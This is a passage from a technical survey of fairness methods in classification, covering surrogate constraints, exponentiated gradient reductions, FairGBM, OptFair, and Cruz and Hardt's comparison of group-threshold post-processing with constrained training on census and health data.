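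The version for error rates does respond to such shifts, because moving the boundary changes who is misclassified. But it mixes the number of errors with their distance from the boundary. Suppose each group has ten true negatives, and the classifier wrongly accepts four people in group A, each at a distance of 0.5, and one person in group B at a distance of 2. The distances add up to 2 in both groups, so the false positive covariance is zero, even though the false positive rates are 40 and 10 percent. If the classifier instead wrongly accepts two people in each group, at a distance of 0.5 in A and 2 in B, the rates are equal but the covariance is 0.075 in absolute value. A strict constraint would reject this classifier even though it satisfies the fairness requirement.

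A few people far from the boundary can therefore dominate the covariance. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, counted such outliers in the test data of logistic classifiers. The outliers made up 7.61 percent of people in Adult, 5.12 percent in COMPAS and 0.82 percent in Bank Marketing, and the classifiers accepted almost all of them. The paper also links unbounded distances to unstable results, which an earlier benchmark had found in the covariance method.

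Flexible models make the weakness worse. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult with a radial basis function kernel, which allows a highly curved boundary. Tightening the covariance constraint had no effect on the demographic parity gap when the model was complex, but it worked better on simpler models. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing its output for a few selected people, which barely affects how many people it accepts from each group.

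They then compared methods on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times and requiring zero covariance. Switching from a linear to a curved boundary almost always increased unfairness under this constraint, especially on Adult and a Dutch census dataset. A dataset of celebrity photographs was an exception, but neither kind of boundary was reasonably fair there.

These experiments tested the linear stand-in for demographic parity and equal opportunity. The evidence against the convex-concave version is weaker. On one synthetic dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that it followed the true demographic parity gap more closely than the linear version did, but was still far from it. On real data, the violation remaining in the 2019 COMPAS experiment was only 0.03 with a linear boundary. The criticism is most serious when someone treats a small covariance as proof of fairness, or applies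 the constraint to a flexible model without measuring the error rates afterwards.

A theoretical guarantee on the fairness gap does not necessarily make a method useful. Lohaus and colleagues tested an earlier method that places upper and lower bounds on the demographic parity gap. On their synthetic data, no classifier could satisfy the method's constraints even when the guaranteed limit was 1.13 in both directions, a limit every classifier meets because the gap can never exceed 1. Their own method, SearchFair, gives the stand-in a penalty weight, measures the actual gap after training, and adjusts the weight by binary search until the gap is close to zero. SearchFair was among the fairest methods on every dataset. On Adult, however, every method produced a nearly constant classifier under demographic parity.

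### Smooth stand-ins that count people

The other remedy is a stand-in that behaves more like a count. Yao and colleagues replaced each distance with a sigmoid,

φ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd))

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A larger α makes the rise steeper. With α = 10, a person wrongly accepted at a distance of 0.5 counts as 0.993, and one at a distance of 2 counts as almost exactly 1. In the example with four errors in one group and one in the other, the stand-in gap would be about 0.30, the same as the true gap, provided the correctly rejected people are well away from the boundary. On Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, the sigmoid brought classifiers closer to demographic parity than unbounded stand-ins did. Yao and colleagues used it as a penalty, which does not set a definite limit on the gap.

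Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, turned two such functions, the sigmoid and the similar smoothed step, into hard constraints. If the stand-in gap in acceptance rates is at most ε and every person's φ is within γ of 0 or 1, the true gap on the training data is at most ε + 2γ. The paper gives ε + γ, which is too small. For example, if φ is 0.9 for everyone in one group and 0.1 for everyone in the other, the stand-in gap is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, but the true gap is 1. No comparable bound exists for the covariance, because distances have no upper limit.

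Khatti and colleagues tested the constraints on a law school dataset with a linear model and on Adult with a small neural network. They required the lower of the two groups' acceptance rates to be at least a chosen fraction of the higher. An ordinary sigmoid missed this target by far, but with α = 50, both functions matched it closely. A covariance constraint could also raise the ratio of the two rates, but there was no simple way to tell which covariance limit would produce a given ratio.

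On Adult, accuracy was 81.4 percent with a required fraction of 0.8 and 80.8 percent with 0.9. Adding a constraint on a second criterion, called "equal impact" in the paper, reduced accuracy to 75.7 percent. Predicting a low income for everyone is 75.6 percent accurate on the same data, so the network satisfied both constraints but learned almost nothing useful.

The steeper functions close most of the gap between what training constrains and what researchers measure, at least for acceptance rates. The main results are for the training data, though Khatti and colleagues report similar ones on test data. The optimization problem is again non-convex, so training may not find the most accurate fair classifier. Training is also slower. A run on Adult took 380 minutes with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance. The same functions could constrain error rates if the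 averages covered only examples whose true label is negative or only those whose true label is positive, but the paper doesn't test equalized odds or compare the method with group thresholds.

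## Training that constrains error rates directly

A proxy such as the decision-boundary covariance can diverge from the error rates it represents. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error rates directly during training. Their "reductions" method trains an ordinary classifier many times on the same data, reweighting the examples each time. It works with any base model that accepts weighted examples, including gradient boosting, and needs the protected attribute only during training.

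### Equalized odds as a list of inequalities

Let h(X) be 1 if a classifier accepts someone with features X. For each group a and each outcome y, the method limits how far the group's acceptance rate may lie from the rate for everyone with that outcome:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(h(X) = 1 | Y = y) ≤ ε

P(h(X) = 1 | Y = y) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y) ≤ ε

With two groups and two outcomes, there are eight inequalities. Each compares a group with the whole population, so the gap between two groups can be as large as 2ε.

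The method chooses a probability distribution Q over many classifiers and draws one from Q to decide each case, which avoids the jumps in a single classifier's error rates. The accuracy and group rates of this randomized classifier are linear in the probabilities, so minimizing its error under the inequalities is a convex problem.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

The next step combines the error and the constraints in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

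L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σₖ λₖ (gapₖ(Q) − ε)

Here gapₖ is the left side of inequality k, and λₖ is the penalty weight for violating it. The weights cannot be negative, and their sum cannot exceed a chosen limit, B. Solving the problem amounts to a game between two parts of the algorithm, a learner that chooses Q to minimize L and an auditor that chooses the weights to maximize it. The auditor can raise L by increasing the weight on any inequality that Q violates, but if Q satisfies them all, the auditor can do no better than set every weight to zero.

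The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The auditor sets each price to λₖ = B · exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)), where θₖ is a running total that starts at zero.
2. The learner trains the classifier that minimizes L at these prices.
3. The auditor measures the new classifier's gaps and adds η(gapₖ − ε) to each θₖ, where η is a step size.

The exponential makes the penalty for violating an inequality grow quickly when the violation is repeated, and it gives the procedure its name, exponentiated gradient. The algorithm stops when neither side could improve its result by more than a tolerance ν. It returns a randomized classifier that chooses among the classifiers from all rounds with equal probability.

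### Prices as example weights

Step 2 is an ordinary classification problem with weighted examples. In the earlier example of 1,400 loan applicants, group B's true positive rate was 0.16 below the overall rate. Suppose the auditor puts a price λ on that shortfall and no price on anything else. The cost formula then gives these weights:

| Applicants | Number | Weight | At λ = 0.1 | At λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
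| Group B, would repay | 100 | 1 + 11.2λ | 2.12 | 6.60 |
| Group A, would repay | 400 | 1 − 2.8λ | 0.72 | −0.40 |
| Both groups, would default | 900 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower penalty, a mistake about a reliable borrower in group B counts about three times as much as one in group A. With the higher penalty, group A's weight is negative, so the method relabels its 400 reliable borrowers as defaulters and gives each a weight of 0.40. This trains the classifier to reject qualified people from the group with the higher rate, which is an explicit form of levelling down.

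Agarwal and colleagues prove that the returned classifier's training error is within 2ν of the best possible and that it exceeds the allowed gaps by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. The proof assumes that the learner solves each weighted problem exactly. Logistic regression and gradient boosting do not, because they minimize a smooth stand-in for the weighted number of mistakes. However, the algorithm measures the gaps using the classifier's actual decisions, so any resulting gap increases the penalty in the next round.

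The guarantee is also loose. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, training can take up to 35 million rounds under the bound and still leave an excess gap of 0.10. Sampling error adds to the gap on new data. With only 100 reliable borrowers in group B, a true positive rate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05.

### Randomized output and grid search

The random choice among classifiers in exponentiated gradient affects only people on whom the classifiers disagree. A more practical drawback is that the method outputs decisions without a usable score, so a lender cannot rank applicants or adjust the threshold later. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared its own model with exponentiated gradient on the Alabama part of ACSIncome. With age as the protected attribute, exponentiated gradient had the better tradeoff between accuracy and fairness on two of three fairness measures,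 but its results dropped sharply when the study replaced accuracy with AUC, which depends on the whole ranking.

Grid search is a simpler version that returns a single deterministic classifier. It trains one classifier for each combination of penalty weights in a fixed grid, and the user picks the one whose tradeoff they prefer. With two groups, equalized odds requires a search over only two weights, one for each outcome, because the adjustment for one group determines the adjustment for the other. Four groups require six weights, so trying ten values for each would mean training a million classifiers.

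### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees as base models and put 75 percent of each dataset into training. Their datasets were:

- Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and again with four groups defined by sex and race (white or non-white).
- A COMPAS file of 7,918 people, whose features included the COMPAS risk scores.
- A law school dataset of 20,649 people, where the task is to predict who passes the bar exam.
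- A Dutch census dataset of 60,420 people, where the task is to predict who has a prestigious occupation.

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" traced the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by running exponentiated gradient with limits ε on fairness violations ranging from 0.001 to 0.1. For equalized odds, the main comparison was the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. For demographic parity, the paper also tested two methods that reweight or relabel the training data.

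On the training data, exponentiated gradient matched or beat every other method, as expected, because it solves for the training frontier. Grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest violations there. On the test data, the two methods were almost indistinguishable.

Post-processing reduced the fairness violation on the test data until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In some comparisons, exponentiated gradient achieved a similarly small violation with a lower error rate, which is the main evidence in its favour. In the others, the two methods matched within statistical uncertainty. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, but the error rate rose noticeably on the Dutch census data.

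The plots compare the two methods only at exact equality of error rates, because they show post-processing as a single point there and exponentiated gradient as a curve. Relaxed post-processing would also have produced a curve, so the plots cannot show that exponentiated gradient is better at moderate violations.

The experiments also do not show how accurate the method is when a classifier may not use the protected attribute, although working without it is one of the method's selling points. Agarwal and colleagues included the attribute among the features to make the comparison with post-processing fair.

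### Fairness constraints inside gradient boosting

Exponentiated gradient has to train a complete model in every round. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, moved the game inside a single run of gradient boosting. Boosting fits each new tree to the gradient of a loss, so FairGBM replaces each error rate with a smooth function of the model's log-odds, f(x):

| Error | Smooth stand-in |
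|---|---|
| False positive (only people with Y = 0) | log(1 + e^f(x)) |
| False negative (only people with Y = 1) | log(1 + e^−f(x)) |

Like the covariance, these functions count mistakes inaccurately. A person with Y = 0 counts as 3.0 mistakes if the model gives them a 95 percent probability of a positive outcome, and as 0.80 at 55 percent. At 45 percent, the person still counts as 0.60, although the model classifies them correctly.

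FairGBM compensates by using the stand-in only to fit trees. Each round adds a tree that reduces the ordinary loss plus a weighted sum of the gaps in the stand-in. The algorithm then updates the weights using the gaps in the actual error rates, so a gap's weight keeps rising while the actual gap remains, even if the stand-in gap has closed.

The theory behind FairGBM again calls for a randomized classifier, which would use a random number of the trees for each decision. This needs no extra memory because a boosted model already contains all its earlier versions. In practice, using every tree for every decision gave similar results without the randomness.

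Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on the five ACS tasks, where they equalized false negative rates between men and women, which is equal opportunity rather than equalized odds. They compared it with unconstrained LightGBM, a boosting package, and with exponentiated gradient and grid search applied to LightGBM. Each method had a budget of 100 trained models. The table shows ACSIncome results for models chosen on validation data with a weight of 0.75 on accuracy and 0.25 on fairness. The fairness figure is apparently the lower of the two groups' error rates as a percentage of the higher.

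| Method | Test accuracy | Fairness | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, unconstrained | 81.1% | 74.6% | 4.6 hours |
| FairGBM | 81.7% | 99.3% | 9.9 hours |
| Exponentiated gradient | 81.6% | 93.8% | 99.4 hours |
| Grid search | 81.8% | 65.8% | 43.8 hours |

FairGBM nearly equalized the error rates in a tenth of the time that exponentiated gradient took. It appeared more accurate than LightGBM because of how Cruz and colleagues selected the models. When they put a weight of 0.95 on accuracy, LightGBM was 82.0 percent accurate and FairGBM 81.8 percent, so nearly equalizing the error rates lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. FairGBM had the best tradeoff on ACSEmployment and tied for the best on the other three tasks.

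The other test used more than 500,000 applications for online accounts at a European bank, about 1 percent of them fraudulent. The bank could wrongly block at most 5 percent of legitimate customers, and the aim was to equalize that rate between people under 50 and older people. With a weight of 0.95 on performance, FairGBM caught 66.6 percent of the fraud with a fairness of 80.2 percent, while LightGBM caught 67.3 percent with a fairness of 36.0 percent. Cruz and colleagues could not test exponentiated gradient because it has no score to adjust to the 5 percent limit. Moving FairGBM's threshold after training would probably have broken its fairness constraint, so they added the limit as another constraint during training.

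These results are good evidence for FairGBM over the older training methods, though exponentiated gradient had only ten rounds per run and ten choices of settings. The study did not test post-processing. Cruz and Hardt later included FairGBM and both reductions in their 11,000-model comparison with group thresholds.

### One theory for training and post-processing

The original exponentiated gradient method handles only two classes. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) presents a version intended for more than two. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the best possible attribute-blind classifier for any number of classes and derived from it a training method and a post-processing method, under the name OptFair.

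With two classes and an equalized-odds constraint, their optimal rule accepts a person with features x when

P(Y = 1 | x) > ½ + ½ Σ λ_ay · [P(A = a, Y = y | x) / P(A = a, Y = y) − P(Y = y | x) / P(Y = y)]

where the sum runs over groups a and outcomes y. Each λ_ay is a net price, which can be negative. The bracket is positive when x makes membership of group a more likely than it usually is among people with outcome y. If group B's true positive rate is too low, its price for y = 1 is negative, and the threshold falls for people whose features resemble those of group B. The rule thus approximates group thresholds by inferring the group, which is the kind of indirect treatment that Lipton and colleagues criticized.

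OptFair can learn this rule during training or by post-processing. The training version alternates between updating the model on a loss weighted by the Lagrange multipliers for the fairness constraints and updating those multipliers, much as exponentiated gradient does. The post-processing version keeps a trained model and adds a second model that estimates a person's group from the features and outcome. It then solves a convex problem to find the multipliers. Unlike the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, it does not need the protected attribute at decision time. Zhang and colleagues prove that both versions approach the optimal frontier as the data grow and the estimates improve.

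The OptFair evaluation used logistic regression on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. It plotted the frontiers of the training and post-processing methods separately, each against other methods that handle several classes. OptFair generally had better tradeoffs across the four datasets, with a larger advantage among the training methods. The comparison omitted exponentiated gradient and group thresholds, so it does not show whether OptFair improves on them for a two-class task like Adult.

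The two versions performed similarly on Adult under a strict demographic parity constraint. Both had a gap of 0.005, and accuracy was 82.8 percent for the training version and 83.2 percent for the post-processing version. On two other tabular datasets, under equalized odds, applying both versions in sequence usually gave results between those of each version alone.

### When accuracy rises under the constraint

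Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes rose as they tightened the constraint, notably under equalized odds on Adult and mostly with training methods. They attribute this to reduced "inherent bias" and cite Agarwal and colleagues, who report small losses of accuracy and do not give this explanation.

Constraining error rates only rules out classifiers, so the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint cannot be more accurate, on the same population, than the most accurate classifier overall. If adding the constraint raises accuracy on that population, ordinary training did not produce the most accurate classifier.

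*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that a fairness constraint can correct for biased training data. Suppose the ideal classifier would accept a set of people in group B, two thirds of whom are true positives, but two thirds of group B's positives are missing from the training data. Negatives then outnumber positives by three to two even among the people who should be accepted, so ordinary training rejects everyone in group B. Equal opportunity rules out that classifier, and it leads training back to the ideal one if the two groups have equal base rates and the data meet some further conditions. Equalized odds also works when positives are missing, but it handles a narrower range of biases than equal opportunity.

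Blum and Stangl's analysis does not explain the result on Adult. They measure accuracy on the true population, whereas the Adult test set comes from the same survey as the training set and shares its biases. If the test set were missing the same positives, rejecting everyone in group B would still be the most accurate rule for that group, so the constraint would appear to lower accuracy. Base rates on Adult also differ greatly between men and women.

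Another possibility is that the constraint prevents overfitting. *Proxy Fairness* (2018) reports that fairness constraints can act as regularization and slightly improve test accuracy. This effect seems unlikely to matter much for a logistic regression trained on data from about 27,000 people, because such a simple model can overfit only a little.

When a fairness method is more accurate than an unconstrained model, more thorough training is a likelier cause than the fairness constraint. Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than unconstrained gradient boosting, and they suggest the extra computation as one reason. They also mention research linking fairness constraints to better learning from noisy labels and to robustness when the data change. In the ACSEmployment results of Cruz and colleagues, with a weight of 0.95 on accuracy, grid search was 83.1 percent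 accurate and unconstrained LightGBM 82.3 percent. But grid search had a fairness of only 74.7 percent, against 90.8 percent for LightGBM, so a reduction in measured disparity does not explain its higher accuracy.

OptFair's training version has more settings to tune than the unconstrained model and weights the loss differently. Either difference could have improved a logistic regression that was not at its best, but Zhang and colleagues did not test these explanations. Tuning the unconstrained model as thoroughly, and choosing its threshold for accuracy on validation data, would show how much of the gain remains.

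## Comparing methods from a common base model

Differences between two fairness methods' frontiers may have little to do with how each method equalizes error rates. Cruz and Hardt identify two errors that distorted earlier comparisons with post-processing. Researchers compared methods that started from models of unequal quality, and they compared post-processing that equalizes error rates exactly with methods that equalize them only partly.

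### Unequal constraints and unequal models

The two-group lending example illustrates the second error. Post-processing classifier P to exact equalized odds gives an accuracy of 0.780. Suppose another classifier, trained under a fairness constraint, has an accuracy of 0.790 and a violation of 0.05. Neither dominates the other. Group thresholds on P's scores reach 0.794 when they are also allowed a violation of 0.05, so the constrained classifier is less accurate at that level of fairness. A reader who saw only the first two results could wrongly conclude that constrained training gains a percentage point of accuracy.

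Now suppose that P is a logistic regression and a different rival uses gradient boosting. This rival has an accuracy of 0.805 at a violation of 0.05, which is higher than any classifier derived from P's scores can reach at that violation. The advantage may come from the rival's fairness method or from gradient boosting, which might have predicted repayment better even without a constraint. To tell which, one needs to know how accurate the rival would have been without the constraint.

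### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt estimate that accuracy with a procedure they call unprocessing, which takes the scores of a fairness-constrained model and sets each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, without a fairness constraint. This is equivalent to solving the relaxed linear program for post-processing with r so large that the fairness constraint has no effect.

Suppose unprocessing raises the rival gradient boosting model's accuracy from 0.805 to 0.820. Its scores are then better than P's, which give an accuracy of 0.807 without a constraint. The rival should therefore be compared with group thresholds applied to its own scores. If those thresholds also give 0.805 at an equalized odds violation of 0.05, constraining the training had no advantage over post-processing.

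Unprocessing should barely change a model that nobody constrained, because such models are usually close to calibrated by group. Cruz and Hardt prove that for a group-calibrated score, the best threshold is the same in every group. Take the applicants in one group whose score is exactly t. A share t of them would repay. If c_FP is the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, accepting one of these applicants costs (1 − t) · c_FP on average, and rejecting one costs t · c_FN. The two costs are equal at

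t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This formula does not depend on the group. When false positives and false negatives count equally, as they do for accuracy, the threshold is one half.

A fairness constraint breaks the calibration. For example, training might add 0.1 to every score in group B, so that applicants with a 50% chance of repaying score 0.6. Unprocessing would move group B's threshold to 0.6 and recover all the lost accuracy, because the order of applicants within the group is unchanged. If the constraint had made the model ignore useful information, the model would rank applicants less accurately, and no threshold could fix the ranking. Unprocessing therefore separates accuracy lost by shifting decisions from accuracy lost by learning a worse score.

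On ACSIncome, Cruz and Hardt found mostly the first kind of loss. Before unprocessing, models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM, the two best constrained-training methods in the study, had little or no overlap with unconstrained models on the plot of accuracy against violation. After unprocessing, the two groups clearly overlapped. Post-processing the unconstrained models moved them into the low-violation region that the constrained models had occupied.

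### The design of the study

The study combined four base models with five fairness methods. Two of the methods pre-process the data. One, learned fair representations, re-encodes the features to hide group membership. The other, the correlation remover, removes the features' correlation with the protected attribute.

| Fairness method | Type | Base models | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Gradient boosting, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
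| Learned fair representations | Pre-processing | All four | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Pre-processing | All four | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Constrained training | All four | 4 |
| Grid search | Constrained training | All except the neural network | 3 |
| FairGBM | Constrained training | Gradient boosting | 1 |

For each scenario, Cruz and Hardt trained each of the 20 pairings 50 times, making 1,000 models, with randomly drawn hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the number of trees). The 11 scenarios were the five ACS tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with two, and MEPS with three. The random draws gave the competing methods a good chance to find their best settings. They also indirectly tested another approach to fairness, which searches for settings that happen to make an ordinary model fair.

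For the ACS tasks, 60 percent of the data went into training, 20 percent into validation and 20 percent into testing. The procedure then had four steps:

1. Train all 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess every model on the validation data and pick the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Set group thresholds on that model's score, again on the validation data, for each limit r from zero up to the model's own violation.
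4. Measure these post-processed versions and all 1,000 original models on the test data.

This is a demanding test because the model is selected without considering fairness. If accurate scores were a poor starting point for fair decisions, some other model should be more accurate than the selected one at low levels of equalized odds violation.

### Results on the census tasks

No model did. At every level of violation on every task, post-processing the most accurate model either dominated the other models or matched them within 95 percent confidence intervals. The intervals come from resampling the evaluation data, so they do not cover variation from retraining. The selected model always used gradient boosting:

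| Task | How the selected model was trained | Accuracy without a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Ordinary gradient boosting | – |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Ordinary gradient boosting | 80.8% |
| ACSTravelTime | Gradient boosting with the correlation remover | 71.3% |
| ACSMobility | Gradient boosting with grid search | 77.0% |
| ACSEmployment | Gradient boosting with the correlation remover | 83.1% |

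For ACSEmployment, one figure caption in the paper gives grid search instead of the correlation remover.

Among the competing methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best frontiers, and neither was consistently ahead. Pre-processing did worse. Learned fair representations could greatly reduce the equalized odds violation, but only with a steep loss of accuracy.

Cruz and Hardt also compared pairs of models directly. From the models of one type on ACSIncome, they took the most accurate and the one with the best average of accuracy and fairness. Neither dominated the other before post-processing. When both received group thresholds, the model that was more accurate before post-processing had the better frontier throughout. This supports the rule of choosing the most accurate model to post-process. The rule holds at both ends of the frontier for a Bayes-optimal score, but theorists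 have constructed cases in which it fails.

Setting a separate decision threshold for each group also gave better control over the remaining violation of equalized odds, because models trained under a fairness constraint varied widely in how well they satisfied it.

### Two groups or four

Most papers on constrained training use only two groups. Cruz and Hardt repeated the census experiments with only white and Black people to give constrained training methods the best chance of disproving the main result. With two groups, there is only one gap in true positive rates and one in false positive rates to close, compared with six of each for four groups.

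Post-processing again matched or dominated every other method, but the problem had become much easier. On ACSIncome, the equalized odds violation of the most accurate model fell from 0.38 to 0.16. On the other four tasks, it was below 0.1 before any fairness intervention, and on ACSMobility and ACSEmployment it was below 0.01.

The unchanged model already nearly satisfies equalized odds on those last two tasks, so a fairness method that did nothing would appear to succeed with no loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt therefore advise against using ACSMobility and ACSEmployment with two racial groups to test fairness methods. The result also means that a decision maker can't reliably use a frontier for two groups to estimate how much accuracy they would lose by equalizing error rates across four, even on the same task with the same base model.

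### Wide intervals on MEPS

The health care survey is a smaller and harder test. Cruz and Hardt trained on 23,380 people, validated on 10,020 and tested on 15,675 from a later survey panel. The task was to predict who would use medical services at least ten times in a year, and the groups were Hispanic, non-Hispanic white and non-white.

Post-processing again matched or dominated the other models, but the confidence intervals were the widest in the study. This weakens the evidence, because wide intervals make it easy for one method to "match" another. Cruz and Hardt add that models trained on so few people may be further from Bayes-optimal, where the theoretical case for post-processing is weakest. Most of the evidence for their conclusion comes from the much larger census tasks.

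### Computing time

Post-processing added little to the time it took to train a gradient boosting model. Most of the extra time went into computing scores for the validation data, and solving the linear program usually took a few seconds. FairGBM also added relatively little. The pre-processing methods took longer, but within the same order of magnitude. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took between ten and a hundred times as long as the base model. Cruz and Hardt also allocated them 64 gigabytes of memory, compared with at least 16 for other methods.

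The study used 20,526 hours of processor time, about two weeks on a 64-core machine. The median model took 10.3 minutes to train and evaluate, but the mean was 112 minutes because a few methods were very slow. Every pairing had 50 attempts regardless of how long each took, so exponentiated gradient and grid search used far more computing time than ordinary gradient boosting. Equal computing time would have favoured post-processing even more.

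These differences grow when a decision maker wants the whole frontier between accuracy and equalized odds, because post-processing can compute each additional point in seconds, while the other methods usually require another training run.

### Where the result may not apply

Cruz and Hardt tested only methods with working public code that fitted their setup, which left out the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues. In its usual linear form, the constraint would probably have done badly in their comparison, because no model based on logistic regression came close to the best frontiers. But that result would be due to the base model and would not show how well the constraint itself works.

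*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) holds the type of base model fixed. It compares decision rules applied to a logistic regression's scores with an earlier training method that minimizes logistic loss and a measure of unfairness together. On Adult, the decision rules had a clearly better frontier. This result supports post-processing but doesn't test equalized odds, because the fairness measure was disparate impact, which compares the groups' acceptance rates.

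On three of the five census tasks, the best underlying score came from a model trained with a fairness method. This seems to conflict with Cruz and Hardt's advice to take the best unconstrained model and set a separate threshold for each group. They reason that if a fairness-trained model has the best unprocessed accuracy, its training must have produced more accurate scores. However, chance may explain much of the pattern, because 250 of the 300 gradient boosting models for each task used a fairness method. If these methods had no effect on score quality, the best model would still use one five times out of six.

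The winning classifiers also used each person's race to make the decision, so the study does not show which method a lender should choose if the law forbids using race.

Some users need a score instead of a yes-or-no decision. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, included Cruz and Hardt's post-processing software and evaluated the methods' scores as well as their decisions. On scores, post-processing and exponentiated gradient both performed much worse than the unconstrained model, even with a limit on unfairness so loose that the unconstrained model already satisfied it. The loss at that limit comes from replacing scores with decisions, not from enforcing fairness. A training method that penalizes unfairness in the scores themselves lost no performance at any limit.

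*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* reports more mixed results than Cruz and Hardt. Constrained training could reach higher accuracy than post-processing, but in most cases it could not reduce the fairness violation as far. The paper attributes the larger violations to optimization, because software can solve the post-processing problem exactly, while constrained training often fails to find the best solution. The higher accuracy may come from a better underlying score, which could be checked by unprocessing the constrained models.

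Gradient boosting may also no longer be the best starting point. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained once on many tables. Given labelled rows from a new table, they predict labels for the remaining rows without further training. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, two such models had the highest average accuracy on 120 tasks built from the ACS data, ahead of gradient boosting with default settings, but they were also among the least fair. By Cruz and Hardt's reasoning, their large violations do not count against them, because group thresholds can remove a violation but cannot improve a poor score. The foundation-model paper instead trains a fair model, which improved fairness by 32 to 75 percent relative to the strongest ordinary foundation model but was 2 to 11 percent less accurate. Group thresholds on the most accurate model would be a natural standard for judging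 that trade-off.

### Features trained for later post-processing

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, published in June 2026, proposes training a neural network's features so that group thresholds work better on them afterwards, instead of training for accuracy alone. Its method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), targets demographic parity.

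The idea rests on a formula for the accuracy regained when a decision maker loosens the fairness limit. Let η be a person's probability of a positive outcome, given their features and group. The more accurate decision about this person is right with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is larger, and the opposite decision is right with the smaller probability. The difference is |2η − 1|. Exact parity pushes the group thresholds away from one half and forces the less accurate decision on everyone in between. Loosening the limit to δ moves the thresholds part of the way back, so

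accuracy at limit δ = accuracy at exact parity + average of |2η − 1| · 1[decision restored]

where the last factor is 1 for people whose decision changes back and 0 for everyone else. The people nearest the exact-parity thresholds change back first, and they add the most accuracy because their η is furthest from one half. GFB therefore trains the features to place more people near those thresholds, while a second term in the loss keeps the predictions accurate.

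The formula describes how quickly accuracy recovers as the limit loosens, but it does not guarantee that the new features give the same accuracy at exact parity as the old ones. Transforming the features also cannot add information. Group thresholds on a Bayes-optimal score are already optimal for demographic parity, so GFB can improve on them only where ordinary training has produced an imperfect score.

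The experiments included two tabular datasets, Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and COMPAS, with race. The table gives the average hypervolume over five runs. Larger values are better.

| Method | Approach | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFB | Features trained for group thresholds | 0.801 | 0.816 |
| FairBayes | Group thresholds on an ordinary network | 0.785 | 0.760 |
| FairBiNN | Constrained training | 0.755 | 0.841 |
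| EPO | Constrained training | 0.724 | 0.819 |
| YOTO | One network that takes the desired tradeoff as an input | 0.649 | 0.644 |

GFB had a higher average than ordinary group thresholds on both datasets, but the advantage was unreliable. On COMPAS, the median difference over the five runs was only 0.002, so a few favourable runs produced most of the average gain. On Adult, the median difference was 0.024, but the reported mean and quartiles imply that ordinary thresholds were clearly ahead in one run. The two methods' frontiers crossed or overlapped on Adult, while GFB's was better on COMPAS. Two constrained-training methods had larger hypervolumes than GFB on COMPAS.

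The comparison avoids the error of holding FairBayes to exact parity, because it tested FairBayes at ten fairness limits, from zero up to the network's own violation. It only partly avoids the error of comparing methods with unequal base models. On the tabular data, every method used the same pretrained feature extractor and a similar network on top of it, but nobody unprocessed the results to check whether the underlying scores were equally accurate. Model selection also differed, using validation hypervolume for GFB and FairBayes and validation loss for the others.

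A common base model also may not be the best one available. Cruz and Hardt's claim concerns group thresholds on the most accurate model, and the GFB experiments did not include gradient boosting. If gradient boosting predicts income on Adult better than this network does, thresholds on its scores might beat every method in the table. The GFB results are evidence that feature training can help a given neural network, though training took 24 to 43 percent longer than with FairBayes on these two datasets. They are not a counterexample to Cruz and Hardt's claim, and the paper leaves equalized odds for future work.

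### Training on private synthetic data

Fairness methods may rank differently when the training data are distorted. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested this with differentially private synthetic data. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what an algorithm releases. Including or changing the record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. The synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the noisy statistics of the real ones, so an organization can share them without sharing the originals.

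The benchmark, published in July 2026, used Adult, COMPAS, the Utah part of ACSIncome and a simulated dataset. Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained gradient boosting, random forest and logistic regression models on synthetic records at 12 levels of ε, from 0.05 to 20, and tested them on real records. They applied eight fairness methods and repeated the experiments with 20 random seeds.

Two post-processing methods were the most reliable. One was a version of Hardt and colleagues' method that randomly changes some yes-or-no decisions. The other, reject option classification, reverses decisions about people close to the threshold. Exponentiated gradient was nearly as accurate as an ordinary model but removed less of the disparity. Grid search usually made little difference.

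To compare the approaches, Angelozzi and Arcolezi measured how far each classifier was from perfect performance with no gap between groups:

distance = √(½ (1 − performance)² + ½ gap²)

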